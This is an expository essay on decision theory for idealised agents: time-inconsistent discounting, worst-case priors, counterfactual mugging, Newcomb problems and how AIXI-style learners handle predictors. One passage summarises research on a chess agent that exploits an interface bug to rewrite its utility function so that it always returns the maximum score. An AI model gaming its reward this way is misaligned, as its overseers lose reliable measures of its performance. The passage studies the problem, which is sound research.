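An agent that knows its weights will change can do better than one that doesn't, though not always as well as one that can commit to a policy in advance. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that weights the rewards of its three cycles by 2, 1 and 2, but in cycle 2 will weight the remaining two by 3 and 1. It can take a reward of 4 immediately, which is worth 8 by its first weights. Or it can take 1 now and then choose between 3 in cycle 2, for a total of 5 by the first weights, and 1 in cycle 2 followed by 3 in cycle 3,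 for a total of 9. An agent that doesn't foresee the change takes the 1, planning to get 9, but switches in cycle 2 and gets 5. An agent that foresees it takes the immediate reward and gets 8. An updateless agent chooses its policy by the first weights and then follows it, so it gets 9.

How much this matters in practice depends on the environment. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes simulations of an agent that knows its environment. The agent was consistent at every setting under geometric discounting and at every setting but one under hyperbolic discounting. At that setting, it kept planning to leave for a delayed reward after one more step and never left. This fits the theorem that non-proportional weights cause a reversal in some environment, though not in all of them.

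*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) tested consistent planning on 50 Atari games. The consistent agent beat an inconsistent hyperbolic one in 40 of them, with a median improvement of 51.3%. But only the consistent agent received the time step as an input. When both agents received it, the consistent agent still did better in 33 games, so part of its original advantage may have come from knowing the time. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that small departures from proportionality, such as rounding errors, reduce the agent's performance only slightly.

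The backward induction needs a last cycle to start from, and an agent with an unlimited lifetime has none. Without discounting, there may be no best plan for the two evaluations to agree on. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the example of a prize worth 1 − 1/t if claimed at cycle t, where waiting one more cycle is always slightly better but waiting forever earns nothing. If the discount weights have a finite sum, rewards after some distant cycle add too little to matter. A best policy then exists, provided rewards are bounded and the agent has finitely many actions and percepts.

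### One prior and an expectation

The proof treats a plan's score as a sum over branches, which is correct for expected reward. But some decision theorists think that an agent with no good reason to favor any one prior should keep a set of priors and choose the option with the best worst-case expectation. Such an agent can reverse its plan even in an action-only environment.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg made urns of the following kind famous. An urn holds three balls. One is red, and each of the other two is black or yellow, in a mix the agent doesn't know. Someone draws a ball and says whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins 9. If not, the agent bets on red or black and wins 9 if it is right. The agent keeps a separate prior for each possible urn:

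| Urn | Plan to bet on black | Plan to bet on red | Bet on black, after "not yellow" | Bet on red, after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, black, black | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| red, black, yellow | 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| red, yellow, yellow | 6 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Worst case | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

At the start, the plan to bet on black guarantees an expected 6, because it wins on black and yellow, which together are always two of the three balls. The plan to bet on red guarantees only 3. After hearing "not yellow", the agent conditions each prior and compares the worst cases again. Black now guarantees nothing and red guarantees 3, so the agent bets on red. If it could choose its bet by tossing a coin, it would do that instead, because the coin guarantees 4.5, but this also departs from the plan.

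With a single prior, the agent could ignore the yellow branch after ruling it out, since the bet doesn't affect what happens there. Here it can't, because both branches depend on the same unknown urn. The urn that is worst for a bet on black is also the one where a yellow ball is most likely, so at the start a possible loss on one branch is offset by a likely win on the other. The worst-case value of the whole plan can't be split into a sum of worst-case values for each branch, because the urn that is worst for the plan need not be the worst on each branch.

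*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives an example in which the agent knows before looking that it will change its mind whatever it sees. It must guess a number that is 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0. It can first observe a signal, but knows nothing about how the signal relates to the number. Its best plan is to guess 1 whatever the signal, which is wrong with probability 1/3. After seeing either signal, though, it considers every probability that the number is 1 possible, so it tosses a coin and is wrong half the time. Free information has made it worse off by the standard it used to plan, which Brown's theorem rules out for an agent with one prior.

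They explain the reversal by imagining a bookie who picks the least favourable prior. The original plan is right if the bookie must pick before the observation, and the revised choice is right if the bookie picks afterwards. An agent that switches from the plan to the revised choice has changed its assumption about which game it is playing. This explanation of the arithmetic seems right to me, but it doesn't settle which game an agent should assume when there is no bookie.

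A condition called rectangularity removes the conflict. A set of priors is rectangular if it contains every prior formed by combining one member's probabilities for the observation with conditional probabilities from any members, possibly a different one for each observation. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) recounts that the economists Epstein and Schneider proved that worst-case preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if the set of priors is rectangular. Grünwald and Halpern add that, without rectangularity, the best choices before and after the observation can sometimes agree even if the full preferences do not.

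Making the urn agent's set rectangular would make its plans consistent but lower its guaranteed payoff. The agent would have to combine "no yellow balls" from the first urn with "every ball that isn't yellow is red" from the third, and so allow for an urn of three red balls, although it knows that exactly one is red. It would then plan to bet on red from the start, which guarantees 3 instead of 6. Infra-Bayesian agents, which also plan for the worst case over sets of hypotheses, need some other way to keep their plans consistent.

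### The same beliefs, goals and memory

The later agent must have the same goal as the earlier one, and the same prior conditioned on what it has seen since. In the earlier example, an agent with a prior of 0.6 for A could look at a light before betting on A or B. If a fault resets that prior to 0.9 while the agent is looking, then after a red light it gives A a probability of 0.18/0.25 = 0.72 and bets on A, although the plan was to bet on B. Under the original prior, the fault lowers the plan's value from 6.6 to 5.

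An agent might also change its own goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score. If the agent evaluates the future with the utility function it will have by then, it gives the replacement the highest possible value. If it uses its present function but doesn't foresee that the replacement will change how it plays, it has no reason to avoid the bug. The paper proves that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function.

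*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) likewise concludes that an agent judging by its present utility function will not choose to change that function or its discounting. By contrast, the agent with shifting weights that settled for 8 would gain 1, measured by its first weights, if it could make its later self keep them. A good value function also doesn't prevent changes the agent doesn't choose, such as damage or reprogramming by someone else.

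Ordinary learning doesn't count as a change of policy because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, a learning algorithm can respond differently as it gains experience while following a single policy that maps histories to actions. They also assume that percepts don't depend on the agent's self-modifications, so the environment can't respond directly to the agent's program.

Finally, the agent must remember its full history, because the proof lets it choose a separate action for each history. An agent that forgot the colour of the light couldn't carry out the plan worth 6.6. It would bet on A either way and average 5. Forgetting can also make an agent face the same decision twice without knowing it, as in the absent-minded driver puzzle. This raises the same problems as copies do.

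### Missing probability

Programs that stop producing percepts leave some probability missing from ξ, and this was enough to make an agent using Hutter's unrolled formula reverse its plan within two cycles. The effect can be more extreme over an unlimited lifetime.

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter describe an environment with two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment. The second gives a tiny reward, ε, and the environment then continues forever with no further reward. An agent that maximises expected reward should take the first action. But the unrolled formula, which they call the iterative value function, "conditions on surviving forever": it counts rewards only along sequences of percepts that never stop. It therefore values the first action at 0, and an agent using it chooses the second, however small ε is.

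The recursive value function, which counts each reward when it arrives, ranks the first action higher. The proof separates the reward before cycle t from the value of what comes after, so it requires this form. Under the iterative function, a reward from before cycle t counts only if the percepts continue to the end, and the agent's later actions can affect whether they do. An edit at h then changes both parts of the score, so the equation for edits fails. In the two-cycle example, the risky second action halved the credit for a reward the agent already had.

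If the probabilities sum to one, the two value functions are equal. AIXI can't meet this condition by excluding the programs that stop, because no algorithm can identify them all. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) instead interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying and assign it to an extra percept that repeats forever with a reward of 0. They prove that every policy has the same recursive value in the new environment as in the old one. Since the new probabilities sum to one, the ordinary proof applies.

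Setting the value of death to 0 affects what the agent does. Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, but here it changes how life compares with death. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are non-negative and seeks it if they are negative. In both cases, planning once and replanning still produce the same policy.

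Wyeth and Hutter see no strong reason to think that missing probability corresponds to the chance of death. They suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next, which gives the agent a set of priors, one for each way of distributing the missing probability. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the recursive value is the worst-case expectation over that set. A similar rule led the urn agent to reverse its plan, but here the worst case after any break in the percepts is no further reward, so the worst case for the whole plan is also the worst on each branch. Wyeth and Hutter find that a policy that maximises this value at the start remains optimal later, except at histories it has zero probability of reaching.

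## When does a predictor make the two evaluations disagree?

An agent with a fixed lifetime, a single prior, stable goals and a perfect memory can still abandon its original plan if something in its environment responds to its policy. In a small example from Cole Wyeth, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the agent can take $10 or refuse it. If it lands heads, the agent receives $1,000, but only if it would have refused the $10 on tails.

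Before the toss, a policy of refusing the money is worth 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 and a policy of taking it is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so updateless evaluation favours refusing. Once the agent has seen tails, taking the money is worth 10 and refusing it is worth nothing, so updating evaluation favours taking it.

### Environments that respond to a policy

In an action-only environment, the probability of the next percept is ν(e | h, a). A policy-dependent environment has one more input:

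ν(e | h, a, π)

Here π is the agent's whole policy. In the coin game, the probability of receiving $1,000 after heads is 1 if π refuses at tails and 0 if π takes, regardless of what the agent does after heads.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) defines such environments by changing the Markov decision process, the usual model of an environment in reinforcement learning. In the ordinary model, the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the agent's action. In the paper's version, both also depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each action. The definition also specifies what reward the agent would get for an action that its policy never takes.

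*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) lets the environment simulate the agent and base its outputs on what the agent would hypothetically do. The paper proposes a battery of such environments as a test of self-reflection, because an agent usually has to pay attention to whatever its percepts depend on, and here they depend on its own hypothetical behavior.

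The probability of a history still splits into two factors, but the policy now appears in both:

probability of a history = (π's probabilities for the actions in it) × ν(percepts ‖ actions, π)

Two policies that act alike along a history can therefore give it different probabilities, because of a difference somewhere else.

### The step of the proof that fails

The proof for action-only environments relied on the equation for edits (change in value from the start = P(h) × change in value at h). To see what a predictor does to this equation, split a policy's expected total reward into the part it earns on runs that pass through h and the part it earns on all other runs:

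score = P(h) × (reward already received along h + value at h) + expected reward from runs that miss h

An edit at h can then change the score in three ways, which add up to the total change:

| Part of the change | Action-only environment | Coin game, editing "refuse" to "take" at tails |
|---|---|---|
| old P(h) × change in value at h | can be anything | 0.5 × 10 = +5 |
| change in P(h) × (reward along h + new value at h) | 0 | 0 |
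| change in expected reward from runs that miss h | 0 | −500 |

In an action-only environment, only the top row is nonzero, which recovers the equation for edits. A predictor can make the other two rows nonzero, and their sum is the edit's side effect. In the coin game the side effect is −500, so an edit that gains 10 at tails lowers the score evaluated from the start by 495.

Updating evaluation omits the side effect. An agent that has reached h takes that as given, so it ignores how its choice there affects the chance of reaching h. It has also ruled out the runs that miss h, so it ignores the rewards in those runs. The two evaluations disagree about an edit exactly when the side effect has the opposite sign to the top row and is larger in magnitude.

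Hutter's version of the proof fails in the same way, because it replaces one maximum over complete response functions with a separate maximum for each percept. In the coin game, the best complete function earns 500. The separate maxima are 500 from heads and 5 from tails, for a total of 505. No policy can earn 505, because the agent must refuse on tails to get the 500 and take on tails to get the 5.

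A predictor can also affect what the agent believes. In an action-only environment, the policy's action probabilities cancel out of the posterior weights. If some environments in the mixture respond to the policy, the same percepts can be likely under one policy and unlikely under another. The agent's beliefs at h then depend on which policy it assumes it has been following.

If the agent meets the other conditions of the proof, the two evaluations can disagree only in a policy-dependent environment, because only such an environment can produce a side effect. But a predictor doesn't guarantee a disagreement. Suppose the prize on heads is $8 instead of $1,000. Evaluated from the start, refusing is then worth $4 and taking is worth $5, so both evaluations favour taking. They also agree if the predictor pays $1,000 to agents that would take the $10, since the side effect and the immediate gain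 then both favour taking.

Bell and colleagues give a more ordinary example. Human drivers who know that a self-driving car always gives way may cut in front of it more often, and the paper cites reports of drivers bullying timid cars in this way. The car's policy of braking when somebody cuts in therefore makes cutting in more likely. But a policy of not braking would sometimes cause a crash, and crashes are so bad that braking would probably still score higher under both evaluations.

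### How accurate the predictor must be, and what a commitment is worth

Suppose the predictor in the coin game forecasts the agent's choice correctly with probability q, whatever that choice is. From the start, refusing is worth

0.5 × q × 1,000 = 500q

and taking is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (1 − q) × 1,000 = 505 − 500q

Refusing is better when 1,000q is greater than 505, so the predictor has to be right more than 50.5% of the time. Below that, both evaluations favour taking. In general, if the sure amount is b and the conditional prize is B, the threshold is 1/2 + b/(2B), which falls toward 1/2 as B grows.

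Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) say in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that when the stakes are high enough, a predictor only has to be slightly better than random. Their examples include people judging whether a spouse will be faithful, employers judging whether an employee is trustworthy and parents guessing what their children intend. Software may be easier to predict, because the predictor may have its source code.

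Before the toss, an updating agent can foresee that it will take the $10 if it sees tails. It knows that a perfect predictor will foresee this too, so it expects to earn $5. If it had a device that forced it to refuse, and the predictor took the device into account, it would expect $500. It would therefore pay up to $495 for the device. If it paid $400, it would end up $600 ahead on heads and $400 behind on tails, for an average gain of $100.

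If the predictor is right only with probability q, the agent would pay at most 1,000q − 505 dollars, which is $395 at 90% accuracy and $95 at 60%. An updateless agent would pay nothing, since it will refuse anyway.

The offer must come before the toss. Once the updating agent has seen tails, being forced to refuse would cost it $10, so it would pay up to $10 to get rid of the device.

### Counterfactual mugging

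Wyeth's game is a version of *Counterfactual Mugging*, a problem that Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009. A trustworthy predictor called Omega tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin and the coin landed tails, then asks for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, provided it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. Evaluated before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of not paying is worth $0. Evaluated after tails, paying loses $100.

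The two games have the same structure. Multiplying Wyeth's amounts by ten and then subtracting $100 from both options on tails gives Nesov's game. Subtracting the same amount from both options can't change which is better, though people may feel differently about handing over money than about declining it.

Nesov points out that an agent that knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to lose $1,000 if it refused Omega's request, and would then prefer to pay the $100. But in his story the agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed. He also stipulates that the agent will never meet Omega again, and that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. These conditions remove the usual reasons for paying, such as protecting a reputation or helping a parallel version of oneself.

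*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game that has the same form but no supernatural predictor. Alice gets a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability, p, that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by reporting his true belief. He can't see Alice's face, but he is good at reasoning about what she would do.

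Suppose Alice has a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it, she may lose 25 cents. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she then loses a dollar whenever her card is high. Her expected loss under this policy is therefore 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob always says 1/2 and she always loses 25 cents.

Switching from hiding low cards to showing them gains 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 cents on the low branch and loses 0.5 × 75 = 37.5 cents on the high branch. An updating Alice who has seen a low card counts only the gain, so she shows it. She therefore can't keep her card secret from somebody who understands how she decides, even though doing so would save her 25 cents on average.

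### Transparent Newcomb

The agent's choice at a history strongly affects the chance of reaching that history in transparent Newcomb, whereas in the coin game its choice at tails has no effect on the chance of tails.

The agent sees two transparent boxes. Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only box B after seeing that it was full. In Arbital's online entry *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, the predictor is right about 99% of the time. If the predictor were infallible, an agent that saw a full box B and considered taking both boxes would have to reason about something impossible.

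*Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* notes that the agent has four policies here, because it can respond to what it sees. At 99% accuracy they are worth:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| take only B | take both | $990,010 |
| take only B | take only B | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take only B | $10,010 |

Under the best policy, the agent takes only box B when it is full, which leaves $1,000 in the other box. An agent that has seen the full box can get that $1,000 by taking both, so taking both is better under updating evaluation.

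Changing the best policy only at the full box, so that the agent takes both boxes there, lowers its expected value by $979,010, the difference between the first and third rows of the table. The extra $1,000 the agent takes when it sees a full box adds 0.99 × 1,000 = 990. The chance of seeing a full box falls from 0.99 to 0.01, which subtracts 0.98 × 1,001,000 = 980,980. The agent now sees an empty box more often and collects the $1,000 from box A when it does, which adds 980. Before the prediction, an updating agent would pay up to $979,010 to bind itself.

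In a comment on Carlsmith (2021), *Can you control the past?*, Nesov writes that a policy determines which instances of an agent exist, as well as how they act. For example, an agent that would take both boxes hardly ever sees a full box.

The predictor's rule has to specify what the agent sees. If the rule were instead to fill box B if and only if the agent is predicted to take only box B, an agent that takes both boxes when B is full, and only B when it is empty, would make every prediction wrong. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, avoid this contradiction by letting predictions depend on the agent's decision rule and not on its eventual decision. They treat a forecast of how the agent would respond to one particular observation as a special case. Other philosophers exclude contrary agents from the game, but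 this is unnecessary if the predictor's rule is about what the agent would do on seeing that B is full.

### Acts or policies, before or after updating

An agent can compare acts while holding the prediction fixed, or compare policies while letting the prediction vary with them. It can also score its options before or after updating on its observations. People often conflate these two choices because an updateless agent both compares policies and scores them using the prior.

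The two evaluations disagree in the standard form of Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The payoffs are the same as in the transparent version, but box B is opaque, and the predictor fills it if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a policy of taking only box B earns $990,000 on average, and a policy of taking both earns $11,000. But if the agent holds the contents of box B fixed, taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more.

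The agent observes nothing before it chooses, so its beliefs at the moment of choice are its prior beliefs, and updating can't explain why the two answers differ. They differ only because one comes from comparing acts and the other from comparing policies. Philosophers also disagree about which to compare. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

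In Bell and colleagues' version of the problem, which uses smaller payoffs, taking both boxes gives 5 more reward than taking only box B under any fixed policy. But a policy that takes only box B with probability p has an expected reward of 5 + 5p, so the best policy never takes both. The Bellman equation, which builds the best policy out of the best action at each step, therefore fails even in a single-step problem.

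The two evaluations disagree only if the environment responds to the probability p itself. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent the problem if the predictor forecasts the action directly, with a fixed accuracy that the agent can't reduce by randomising. The reward then depends only on the action, and taking one box has the higher expected reward.

In the coin game, both choices matter. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent has seen tails:

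| What the agent compares | Scored after updating on tails | Scored from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Acts, with the prediction held fixed | taking is better by 10 | taking is better by 5 |
| Policies, with the prediction varying | taking is better by 10 | refusing is better by 495 |

Comparing policies after updating doesn't help, because the agent has already ruled out the heads branch, where the policy would have earned the $1,000. Comparing acts from the prior doesn't help either, because the agent counts the heads branch again but treats the prediction there as unaffected by its choice. MacDermott and colleagues conclude more generally that to act as it would have bound itself to act, an agent must both choose a decision rule and stop conditioning on its observations.

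In standard Newcomb, an agent using the usual form of causal decision theory takes both boxes. An agent using evidential decision theory, which picks the action that would be the best news, takes only box B, because doing so is evidence that the box is full. In transparent Newcomb, both agents take both boxes. The evidential agent does so because, once it can see the million, it learns nothing more about box B from its own choice. Agents using updateless versions of either theory take only box B in both problems.

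MacDermott and colleagues also say it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a policy while conditioning on observations differs from choosing an act. That seems right for evidential decision theory, since an act and the policy behind it are evidence for each other, but seems wrong for causal decision theory. In the standard Newcomb problem, the agent has no observations to condition on, and by their own account a causal agent takes both boxes if it chooses an act and one box if it chooses a policy.

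An agent can also revise its beliefs and still account for the side effect. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) describes the update rule that infra-Bayesian agents use to keep their plans consistent. When an observation rules out part of the future, the rule adds the expected reward from that part to a running total, called the offset. In the coin game, if the agent calculates an offset for each policy, the offset after tails is 500 for refusing and 0 for taking. The tails branch adds 0 for refusing and 5 for taking. The agent still compares 500 with 5, so it refuses.

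Aryal and colleagues also built such an agent and ran it on standard Newcomb with payoffs of 10 and 1. It took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below, which matches the threshold formula. The test shows that the agent chose well between policies, but it doesn't test the update rule, because the agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start and had nothing to observe before choosing.

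### The case for refusing the $10

An agent that has seen tails knows that refusing costs it $10. The argument for refusing anyway starts with the fact that, over many plays with a perfect predictor, agents that refuse average $500 and agents that take the $10 average $5. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, add that an agent choosing whole policies can always imitate one that conditions on its observations, but not the reverse. So, measured by expected reward under the prior, choosing policies never does worse, and it does better where the methods differ.

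The updating agent accepts this standard before the toss, which is why it would pay $495 to bind itself. MacDermott and colleagues observe that an agent can get the same result without paying to bind itself, by acting as it would have bound itself to act if it had had the chance. A commenter on Nesov's post similarly says that if you want to be the kind of person who pays when asked, you have to pay when somebody asks.

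A defender of updating can reply that the agent's only problem is that it can't bind itself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argue this way about a different puzzle, in which Satan offers Eve infinitely many slices of an apple. Each slice is worth eating, but eating infinitely many gets her expelled from Eden. If Eve decides slice by slice, she eats them all and ends up much worse off than if she had refused every one. They conclude that an agent in this position would benefit from being able to commit itself, but isn't irrational for lacking that ability.

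Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, examines the principle behind this reply, which is that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it happens only to agents that can't bind themselves. The principle would excuse an evidential agent in transparent Newcomb, because such an agent would bind itself to take one box before seeing the contents, but it wouldn't excuse a causal agent in standard Newcomb if the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born. No commitment by the agent could then cause a different prediction, so a causal agent would take both boxes even if it could bind itself. Meacham thinks we should reject the principle. If he is right, the updating agent's poor average in the coin game does count against it.

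Another argument uses a symmetric version of Nesov's game. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and it then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 for certain. An agent that ignores the branch that didn't happen, and treats the prediction about it as fixed, never pays and never gains anything. The paying agent does better on both sides of the coin, so the argument doesn't depend on averaging over them.

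But this argument doesn't fully apply to the original game. In the symmetric version, an agent may realise that its reasoning will lead to the same answer on heads and tails, so it can pay to get the $10,000 on the branch it is actually in. In the original game, an agent that has seen tails has no such reward to gain.

### The case for taking the $10

After tails, refusing can't bring the agent the $1,000, and taking the $10 costs it nothing. The $500 figure for refusing is an average over two branches, and the agent now knows that it is in the one where refusing earns nothing.

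The comparison of average winnings is also less persuasive once the coin has landed, because among agents that see tails, those that take the money are $10 richer. In Transparent Newcomb, by contrast, agents that would take only the full box usually leave with $1 million and those that would take both usually leave with $1,000, so the one-box policy still does better when judged only by actual winnings.

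Defenders of causal decision theory have a reply to this. Meacham quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who say that if a good predictor richly rewards irrational behaviour, irrational agents will get rich. On this view, the winnings are evidence of what the predictor rewards, not of which choice is rational. Meacham finds the reply consistent but unsatisfying, because somebody who doubts that taking both boxes is rational has no reason to accept it. Gibbard and Harper add that agents who follow evidential decision theory take one box in the standard problem, but they too end up poor in transparent Newcomb, where the boxes are see-through.

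Wyeth accepts that an agent facing the coin game would want to become updateless for its future decisions, but sees no strong reason for an agent to set aside what it already knows. If the agent learns that the coin landed tails before it hears about the bargain, taking the $10 seems to be its best option. This separates making a commitment from acting as if one had made it. Pettigrew draws a similar distinction between planning to condition and actually conditioning.

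The value of refusing also depends on which other predictors the agent might have met. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines "No-mega", which pays $10,000 to agents that would not have given Omega the $100. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. An updateless agent's answer therefore depends on the probability its prior gives to meeting No-mega, whereas an updating agent that has met Omega and seen tails doesn't need to estimate p.

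Both sides agree that refusing was worth 495 more before the toss and that taking is worth 10 more after tails, so more evidence about the coin or the predictor would not settle their dispute. The case for refusing seems decisive for someone designing an agent before the toss, at least if the designer shares the agent's prior. If an agent has already seen tails and never made a commitment, the case for refusing depends on whether it still has any reason to follow the evaluation made before the toss.

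The disagreement might disappear if the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent and the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* suggests that this uncertainty would lead causal and evidential agents to behave as if they were updateless.

In the coin game, suppose the predictor runs one simulation if the coin lands heads, and shows the simulated agent tails. An agent that sees tails then has an even chance of being the simulation. If it is the simulation, refusing causes the real agent to receive $1,000. If the agent cares about the real agent's money, refusing is worth 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 and taking is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same figures as before the toss. An updating agent would therefore refuse. The two evaluations agree here only because the forecast comes from a simulation that the agent can't distinguish from itself.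 If the predictor reached the same forecast by analysing the agent's source code without running it, they would still disagree.

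## Can an AIXI-style agent represent a predictor or learn to deal with one?

AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment, including programs that simulate agents and respond to what the simulated agents do. So AIXI can represent forecasts, but it can't represent the fact that a forecast would have been different if its own policy had been different.

### Simulations inside the mixture

In the coin game, the agent can take $10 after tails, and it receives $1,000 after heads only if it would have refused the $10. Suppose an environment program implements this game by running a simulated agent. After heads, it shows the simulated agent tails and pays $1,000 if the simulated agent refuses the $10. AIXI's environment class includes this program. But the program's code determines what the simulated agent does, and AIXI's value formula varies only the actions fed into the program, not its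 code. The simulated agent therefore makes the same choice under every policy that AIXI compares.

Suppose the mixture gives a probability of 0.9 that the simulated agent refuses. The table compares AIXI's calculation before the toss with what each policy would earn if a perfect predictor were really forecasting AIXI's policy:

| Policy at tails | AIXI's expected total | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
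| refuse | 450 | 500 |
| take | 455 | 5 |

After seeing tails, AIXI also prefers taking. The proof requires this because the mixture is still action-only. Both evaluations recommend the same policy and overestimate its value by $450.

A more accurate belief about the forecast wouldn't fix this. If AIXI becomes certain that the predictor expects it to take the money, it values taking at 5, which is correct, and refusing at 0, which is 500 too low. It never discovers the error because it never refuses. (No program in the class can simulate AIXI exactly, since AIXI is incomputable, but a computable agent with a smaller mixture would have the same problem.)

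Adding more action-only environments wouldn't help either. Alexander and colleagues describe an environment that starts by simulating the agent at a history in which it has just taken action b. The environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent would take action a next and 0 if not, then gives no reward afterwards. Suppose one agent always takes a, and a second does the same except at that history, where it takes b. Neither agent takes b first, so neither reaches the history, and every action-only environment gives them the same reward. This environment gives the first agent 1 and the second 0.

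### Newcomb's problem as an action-only environment

In standard Newcomb, the agent sees nothing between the moment the predictor fills box B and the moment it chooses. A program can therefore wait for the action and fill the box afterwards, and the percepts will be the same. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the program needs only these probabilities:

ν($1,000,000 ‖ take only B) = 0.99

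ν($1,000 ‖ take both) = 0.99

The remaining 1% goes to $0 and $1,001,000 respectively. This environment is action-only, and taking one box scores higher under both evaluations. The program gets the physical order of events wrong, but this makes no difference to an agent that only predicts percepts.

AIXI's mixture also contains programs in which the box's contents don't depend on the action. Suppose the predictor is perfect, the programs in which the reward follows the action have total weight w, and the rest have fixed contents. Taking one box instead of two gains $999,000 if the reward follows the action and loses $1,000 if the contents are fixed, so it is better if w is above 0.001.

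Repeated play can raise w. Suppose a rival program fills the box by tossing a fair coin. Each time the contents match the action, the odds of "the reward follows the action" against the coin-tossing program rise by a factor of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so ten matches raise them by a factor of about 926. A program that lists the contents in advance could fit the data perfectly, but if the agent's choices follow no simple pattern, each round adds about one bit to the program's length and so halves its weight.

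An agent that always takes one box can't tell this hypothesis apart from "the box is always full", but it doesn't need to as long as w stays above 0.001. If it takes both boxes, it will probably get only $1,000, which would rule out the always-full hypothesis.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, generalizes this argument in a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). A realistic agent has to learn everything it knows, including that the predictor is reliable, and learning normally takes repeated experience. Kosoy argues that in repeated Newcomb, any reinforcement learning algorithm will learn to take one box because that earns more money. The agent comes to believe that taking one box causes the money to appear. The "causal" relationships in its learned model don't have to match the physical ones.

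Some experiments support this. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that basic, unmodified learning algorithms learned the action with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem. Alexander and colleagues wrote the problem as a short program that keeps a copy of the agent, gets the copy's choice before each round, and fills the box accordingly. Standard learning agents quickly learned to take one box without any information about how the program worked.

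A predictor that forecasts only from the agent's past choices is even easier for AIXI to represent. Those choices are part of the history, so the environment is already action-only. Suppose the predictor fills the box if and only if the agent took one box in the previous round. Taking both boxes now gains $1,000 but costs $1,000,000 in the next round, so the agent should take one box unless it weights the next round less than a thousandth as much as this one.

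Abram Demski raised this exception in reply to Kosoy. An agent with very steep discounting would take both boxes at every meeting, yet would prefer to have been the sort of agent that predictably takes one. Demski thought this pointed to a fault in how the agent decides. Kosoy thought the agent was right to take both, since it cares mostly about the present round. Kosoy's answer seems right if the predictor knows only the record, because nothing the agent does in the first round can change the first forecast. Demski has a stronger case if the predictor has the agent's source code and can forecast the first round correctly.

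### Predictors that know only the probabilities

Kosoy's claim covers any reinforcement learning algorithm, but Bell and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict it. They study value-based learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward each action brings in each situation and usually take the action with the highest estimate. They show that these learners can converge only to policies that are ratifiable, a term they borrow from philosophy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest expected reward given that the agent follows that policy.

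Suppose a learner's policy settles down while the learner keeps trying every action occasionally. Its estimates then approach the true average rewards under that policy. Since the learner increasingly chooses only the actions with the highest estimates, those actions must be the best ones given the policy.

In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with probability p regardless of the agent's actual choice. Taking one box earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 5 + 10p. A learner that nearly always takes one box earns about 10 per round, but about 15 when it occasionally takes both, because the opaque box is usually still full. It therefore takes both more often, which lowers p, until it takes both every time and earns 5. Always taking one box would earn twice as much, but that policy isn't ratifiable.

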